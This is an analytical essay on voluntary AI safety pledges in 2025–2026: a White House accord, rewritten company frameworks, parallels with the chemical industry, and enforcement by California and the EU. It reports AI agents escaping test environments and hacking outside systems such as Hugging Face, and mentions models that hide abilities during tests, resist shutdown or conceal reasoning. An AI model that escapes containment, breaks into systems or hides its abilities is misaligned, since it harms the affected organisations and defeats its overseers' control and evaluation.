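1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in relation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
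2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

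Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI clearly prompted the point about hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and how Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. These accidents happened during testing. All three companies had promised in 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities, but that promise did not cover keeping the tests contained. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing the accidents.

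Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. The third and fourth layers go furthest beyond the earlier pledges. In 2023 the companies agreed to let outsiders test their models, whereas an auditor under the accord examines whether the company's whole system of controls works. But the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because its four layers include no threshold at which a company must hold a model back.

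Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", but he announced no way to enforce the accord. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said after the meeting that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

### The companies that did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. The two companies' reasons are unclear. Both had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges and published safety frameworks, so they were not opposed to voluntary promises in general.

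Two weeks earlier, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct that would bar its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). This hardly explains why it did not sign the accord, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also had their own rules and signed anyway. The two companies are also unlikely to have thought that the accord was only for specialist AI developers, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed it.

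No foreign developer signed the 2026 pledge either. The Seoul commitments had included companies from China, France and South Korea, but the 2026 pledge was an agreement between the US president and American executives. It has the narrowest membership of the three, though it did gain xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments of 2023.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

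| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

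The dates make the accord easier to check. By January, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, which makes this last commitment weaker than the others.

The list sets no deadline for completing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every listed deadline, and still have no completed audit a year later. The order of the dates is also slightly odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards to audit.

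Even a prompt audit might reveal little. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company planned to test its models only for help with chemical weapons, an auditor could truthfully report that the tests had gone ahead as planned. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

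### Promises that companies broke

A company has broken a promise if the promise was clear and the company neither kept it nor withdrew or changed it. Few cases are that simple, and the clearest involve dates. The Seoul signatories that published no framework by February 2025 missed a deadline they had agreed to nine months earlier. xAI published a draft that month and wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, but it took six.

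Whether Google broke its pledges when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is more disputed. The company presented the model as the most capable available but published no safety report until about three weeks later, and that report was short. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had earlier described the first release as experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model. But neither the 2023 nor the 2024 pledge specified how soon after a release a report had to appear.

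Even pledges with specific numbers can be hard to assess. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to its share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The four-year period does not end until 2027, however, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's progress because it did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used.

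### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies much more often change the promise first. The next table lists some of the main changes in 2025 and 2026 that weakened an earlier commitment, according to the companies' own documents and announcements.

| Company and date | Before | After | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | No such list | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies and governments should work together on national security |
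| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion was one of the severe risks it tracked in its safety framework | Other company policies cover persuasion | Rules on how people may use its products suit this risk better |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards did not depend on rivals | It may lower them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The level of risk in the world would already have changed |
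| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security for its more dangerous models had to hold against a wide range of insiders | Insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights no longer count | A later, stricter security level would deal with them |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | It no longer promises to do this alone, whatever its rivals do | A pause by one company might not make the world safer |

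Anthropic's change of February 2026 is probably the most important, because the promise to pause was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The company introduced the policy in 2023 partly because it hoped competitors would copy it and governments would turn it into law. When it announced version 3.0, it said this had only partly happened. It added that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a dangerous line, and that governments had become more interested in economic growth than in AI safety. It also said that one company could not achieve alone some of the protections the policy would eventually require, such as security against the most capable states.

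Anthropic replaced the old promise with one list of what it would do by itself and another of what it thought the whole industry should do. It also made new commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, let outside reviewers examine some of these reports, and publish safety goals and grade itself against them. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks of Anthropic's models but have less assurance that it will stop if the risks are serious.

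The argument about rivals has some force. If one careful developer stops while others continue, it alone is put at a disadvantage, and the public may end up depending on less careful companies. Gunningham described this assurance problem in the chemical industry. Anthropic allowed for it before OpenAI did. A footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

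If several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival does, one reckless release could give all of them an excuse. OpenAI attached conditions that reduce this danger. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and it would be deciding while losing customers to that rival.

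The timing of Anthropic's change in May 2025 also invites suspicion, because it took effect about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet the security standard for the first time. Anthropic may have only then worked out in detail what the standard should cover, as is normal when putting a rule into practice. But a company that knew it was about to fail its own standard would have made the same change, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

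Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only inside the company. Frameworks need regular revision because AI changes so fast, and a company that could never loosen its rules would probably write fewer of them.

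Openly rewriting a promise is also better than quietly breaking it, because critics can compare the two versions and ask why the company changed it. But the public still gets less than it was offered. Someone who trusted Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause no longer had that reason by March 2026, even though Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy.

### Promises that were never precise

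Many promises are too vague to check. The 2023 promise on model weights, for example, was to "invest in" cybersecurity and protection against insiders, which every large technology company does. A company could spend very little, disclose nothing, and still have kept that promise, so the zeros that Wang and colleagues gave to 11 companies are not evidence that those companies broke it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without publishing a safety report, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. Whether this was consistent with the 2023 commitments depends on whether "frontier" refers to the best models in 2023 or the best models at the time of release. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but OpenAI already had more capable models on the market.

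The Seoul commitments gave companies a precise deadline but only vague requirements. Each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk, and most have worded theirs in ways that leave a lot of room for judgement. If a framework rules out releasing a model that gives "significant" help to someone making a weapon, two honest experts could disagree, given the same test results, about whether the company may release it.

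The 2026 accord has the same weakness, because its signatories promised "robust" controls and "independent" auditors without defining either word. It is unclear, for example, whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one AI company counts as independent. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 could define "robust", but they are internal, and the companies have agreed only to have them in place.

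## How far the chemical industry's experience applies to AI

The AI pledges resemble Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s. In both cases, companies under public suspicion wrote most of the rules themselves, left important terms undefined and agreed to no penalties. But free-riding in the chemical industry depended on several conditions, some of which are weaker in AI and others stronger.

| Condition | Chemicals | AI |
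|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes, judging by share prices | Probably, at least in politics |
| Poor performers can hide among the members | Easily, among 130 to 160 firms | Less easily, among a few famous ones |
| Careful work puts a firm behind its rivals | Somewhat | Probably much more |
| Membership reduces outside pressure | Some evidence for inspections | Little sign of it since the 2026 incidents |
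| Outsiders can compare firms' results | For toxic emissions | Hardly at all |
| Someone can punish a broken promise | The association could, but didn't | California and the EU can, within limits |

### Whether one company's accident hurts the others

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anthropic soon reported break-ins by its own models. If the public judged each AI company separately, it should have lost trust mainly in these two.

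Polls do not show this clearly. In August, CNBC asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted various executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman, compared with 70% for Elon Musk of xAI and 71% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than three in four did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Respondents did make some distinctions, trusting Microsoft's Satya Nadella most, at 35%. People also have many reasons to dislike Musk or Zuckerberg, and a single survey cannot show how opinion changed after the incidents.

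Public opinion of AI in general has worsened, but the incidents explain at most part of this. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. A three-point change could easily be due to chance. Pew Research found that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, so distrust was growing long before the hacking incidents.

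Politics provides better evidence that the damage spread. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, set out in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the incidents and the backlash made the fund's positions untenable, although they also blame its own mistakes and anger among OpenAI's staff. If the backlash leads to new laws, they will also bind developers whose models never escaped.

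Legal trouble has been more limited to the companies that had incidents. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, and the European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission's first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Virkkunen did not name the providers, so other companies may have received requests too.

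AI developers therefore seem to share a reputation, and the small number of leading companies weakens the free-rider problem only slightly. In the earlier example, ten firms shared a reputational gain of 20, so each got 2. Six equal firms would get about 3.3 each, still far less than the 10 the work cost. Reputation alone would justify the work only for a company that got at least half of the total gain.

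### Why racing may be a bigger problem than hidden laggards

Adverse selection is probably a smaller problem in AI than in the chemical industry. A chemical company with leaking tanks could join Responsible Care and go unnoticed among more than a hundred other members. The six companies that signed the 2026 accord cannot hide this way, because journalists and researchers already watch each of them. Meta and Google also do not need the accord to look respectable, while an obscure solvent maker might benefit from being associated with Dow and Du Pont.

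Anyone can also look up which companies have made the weakest promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a second version of their study of 12 safety frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that seven gave no role to internal auditors. Most also had no senior executive in charge of risk.

Members' conduct is much harder to see. Duball describes company emails, seen by The New York Times, in which OpenAI's executives called before the Hugging Face hack for faster testing of models. The testing lacked adequate security checks. Outsiders learned this only after the hack, so moral hazard remains possible even when everyone knows who the members are.

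The emails also suggest that a company may do less safety work because it fears a rival will release a better model first, which is a different motive from free-riding on a good name. Chemical companies had competitors too, but a scrubber usually raised a plant's costs without threatening the company's place in the market. An AI developer that spends three extra months on tests may lose customers, staff and investors to a company that does not wait.

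Suppose a firm has a reputational gain of 2 and faces outside pressure of 4. Under the incentive condition, it will do safety work that costs up to 6. The delay from careful testing costs it 4 if its rivals also test carefully, but 10 if they rush ahead. The firm will therefore do the work only if it expects its rivals to do the same.

This is the assurance problem that Gunningham saw among chemical companies. Auditors who report to the other signatories could be enough to stop a race among willing companies, but stopping free riders would also take a penalty. If outside pressure in the example were 9 instead of 4, the firm would do the work whatever its rivals did, so strong public scrutiny helps with both problems.

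Companies' own documents support the racing explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI cited competitors when they loosened their promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their rivals, which could lower standards at all of them over time. But the companies' stated reasons may not be their real ones, since keeping up with competitors is a more flattering explanation than expecting nobody to notice.

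An agreement among the leaders also leaves out companies that could restart the race. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that models anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest downloadable models come from China. Musk has proposed that the main American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release, but Rubio-Licht (2026) writes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that getting Chinese companies to cooperate may be difficult. A developer outside an AI agreement can make it harder for everyone else to keep, whereas free riders outside Responsible Care only benefited from the industry's better reputation.

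### Whether pledges have stood in for law

Duball calls the 2026 accord a stopgap for federal legislation. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, likewise says the executives agreed to voluntary measures "in lieu of new federal rules". But President Trump already opposed such rules, and Congress was deadlocked. After the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had become obsolete, and blamed technological change and a lack of consensus. There might therefore have been no new federal rules even without the accord.

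There is better evidence that the accord replaced something stricter than a pledge. In the summer of 2026, the White House drafted an executive order that would have set up an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese-language news article, reports that the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also advised Trump against a standards body that other companies were discussing. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg and Huang were promoting the accord.

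This fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which an industry does just enough that a stricter rule isn't worth fighting for. But the order had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so this does not prove that the accord blocked the regulator. The two men may also have preferred a pledge because they sincerely believed that a regulator would slow useful work.

The accord does not seem to have ended the demand for regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll completed two days before the signing found that 91% of Americans thought it important to establish guardrails for AI and that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The poll does not measure the accord's effect on public opinion, but in mid-October Hashim and Irwin still described voters as overwhelmingly in favour of regulation. The administration's AI task force had also asked for a report on the risks and assigned an official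 to set up a system for reporting incidents.

Some AI companies have supported laws as well as pledges. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A firm that signs pledges only to avoid legislation would be unlikely to support such a law, unless it hoped to shape one it could no longer prevent.

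Signing voluntary safety commitments has not protected companies from lawsuits. The plaintiffs in the class action over Hugging Face argue that OpenAI broke a California anti-hacking law and can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense. Eight state attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children. They borrowed their approach from New Mexico's case against Meta, so a lawsuit against one company can lead to lawsuits against another, even when the companies did different things.

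### What the EU offers companies that sign its code

The EU has openly given companies a reason to sign a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks these models pose, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

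The Commission said it would supervise signatories mainly by checking that they followed the code, while other companies could expect more requests for information. It can consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

This deliberately reduces scrutiny, much as the EPA did when it made reporting easier for members of its Performance Track program. It need not be a mistake, because signatories have to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, which gives officials something to check. Officials can also spend more time on companies that refuse to sign, as the Mexican authorities seem to have done with plants that had no certificate. But a company could write a good framework, receive lighter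 supervision, and then neglect the safety work.

So far, signing has done little to spare OpenAI or Anthropic regulatory scrutiny. After the 2026 incidents, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin's account of reporting by Euronews, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

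These cases show that signing does not protect a company after a serious public incident, but not how officials treat signatories that stay out of the news. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the hack, so there is no earlier enforcement to compare with these cases.

### Why nobody can repeat King and Lenox's study

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because members and non-members had to report the same kinds of emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. AI has no equivalent. A comparable study would need public counts of each company's safety failures, using one definition, for both signatories and non-signatories, from several years before and after the signatories joined. It would also need a measure of each company's size or use, because a model with a billion users will cause more incidents than one with a thousand.

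Researchers would then have to weight the failures by how much harm they could do. King and Lenox could use the EPA's spill limits to roughly compare arsenic with isopropyl alcohol, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a hacked website with useful advice on making a virus. The worst outcomes people worry about have never happened, so counting them would not show whether a company had been careful or lucky.

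Tests of the models themselves could provide some of the missing data, but they are less reliable than measurements of smoke. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science of assessing these systems, that published results often leave out their uncertainty, and that a model can change after someone has certified it. A model might also hide its abilities during a test, according to Stelling and colleagues, whereas a chemical behaves the same whether or not it is being monitored.

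Even with perfect data, there would be too few companies. Suppose researchers compare yearly improvement at six signatories and six other developers. Roughly, the smallest difference they could distinguish from chance is

t × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of firms in the two groups, SD is how much yearly changes usually vary between firms, and t is about 2.2 for a sample this small. King and Lenox's chemical firms typically moved by about 0.4 a year. If AI companies varied as much, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.2 × 0.4 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 0.51, more than ten times the 0.045 that King and Lenox found.

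Ten years of data would help but would not be enough. Even if each year counted as independent evidence, each group would have 60 observations and the smallest detectable difference would fall only to about 0.15, which is still three times too large. The years would not be independent, because a company with poor security one year will often have it the next. Nearly all the leading American developers have also signed some voluntary commitment, so the comparison group would consist mostly of foreign or much smaller companies.

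Researchers could learn more by studying particular practices than by comparing members with non-members. Independent testers could repeat a random sample of each company's safety tests, as the technicians in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. Investigators could also publish detailed accounts of serious incidents. Either method could reveal that a company had reported work it had not done, though neither would measure the average effect of signing a pledge.

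Public incident reports would be a start. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which plans to publish yearly summaries from 2027. But the summaries will combine the reports without naming the companies, so outsiders will not be able to compare them. The federal task force's reporting system could allow this comparison if it covered all companies and named them.

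### What California and the EU can enforce

California's frontier AI law (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Responsible Care never had comparable legal backing, although some Canadian companies had feared that courts would treat its principles as legally binding.

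The main weakness is that each company still writes the promises it must keep. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, and note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it riskier for companies to quietly ignore their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

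The EU's rules go further because they impose duties that a company cannot rewrite. The Commission can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in sales could gain $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught. One violation in California would add an expected penalty of at most $100,000, which is trivial. The maximum EU fine would be $300 million, so the expected penalty would be up to $30 million. That is still less than the gain, but together with the damage to its reputation it might be enough to change the decision. (Apart from the legal limits, these numbers are invented.)

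The reach of the EU's powers is also unclear. The AI Act exempts research, and the 2026 incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers them, while people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover one of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, when the company knows least about what the model can do.

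### The proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could apply common rules to all of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the talks on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

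The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 reports that it would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. This could fix some of the problems with existing pledges. If one body defined "independent" and "robust", companies could no longer choose their own definitions, and an auditor would have to satisfy someone other than the client.

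The three companies modeled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them. But FINRA has two advantages that the planned body lacks. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises it. An AI company that disliked a ruling from a purely private body could leave and keep selling its models.

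The founders may have preferred a body with federal oversight, which they sought first, turning to a private one only after the executive order stalled. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. The later stage is the important one because it would remove the option of leaving.

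The September plan stated no enforcement powers for the body and gave it a narrow initial scope. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to fall under the first assessments, although they might be included later if their models became more capable. Some people in the industry also worried that the rules would keep out smaller competitors. Chemical associations faced the same antitrust problem, but it is more serious here because three of the market leaders would be designing tests for everyone else.

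Relying on AI companies for money and access could weaken the body even if every developer joined. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that no money from AI companies go towards deciding what counts as "safe". Evaluators also need a guaranteed right to examine models, since each company now decides what to show them and when. Even with secure funding and full access, a body that couldn't order repairs could do little about a company that ignored its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

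The planned body would still improve on self-assessment. It could resemble the nuclear industry's institute if the companies opened their work to one another's experts and a government regulator backed the body. With neither, it would be closer to Responsible Care after 2005, when auditors checked members' procedures but could not punish anyone.

### The case for and against voluntary AI pledges

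The most obvious argument for pledges is that they can be made faster than regulation. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Six companies signed the White House accord about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Signing does not guarantee safer testing, but even a few months of better precautions could matter in a field that changes this quickly.

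Pledges also let companies find out what works before a legislature requires it. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Lawmakers in 2023 would have struggled to specify the tests for biological-weapons risk that led Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. Once one company has published a precise threshold or hired an outside evaluator, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impossible.

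The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can become drafts for law. Companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks, and 16 months later California passed a law that requires them. The EU also built such frameworks into its code. The chemical industry's codes came to overlap heavily with the law too, but the connection in AI is more direct, because legislators adopted a kind of document that companies had invented. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation that included independent testing, although they disagreed about the government's role.

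Critics reply that a company's draft will leave out whatever the company finds most inconvenient, and that a legislature that copies it may mistake the industry's preferences for the limits of what is practical. Pledges also make it easy for politicians to appear to have acted. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people". A pledge without penalties provides none of these, and it may fail when the pressure to release a model is greatest.

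This objection is strongest where a legislature is ready to pass a good law, because a pledge that delays the law does harm. In Washington in September 2026, the alternative to the accord was probably no federal rule, so even modest promises were worth having, provided that nobody treated them as a reason to stop asking for more.

Lawmakers can also keep the benefits of experimentation without letting companies set their own standard. For example, they can require every framework to state which test results would stop a release, but let engineers choose the tests. The EU's code partly does this by setting criteria for what a framework must contain. California punishes companies for breaking their promises, which does little to constrain a company that promised very little.
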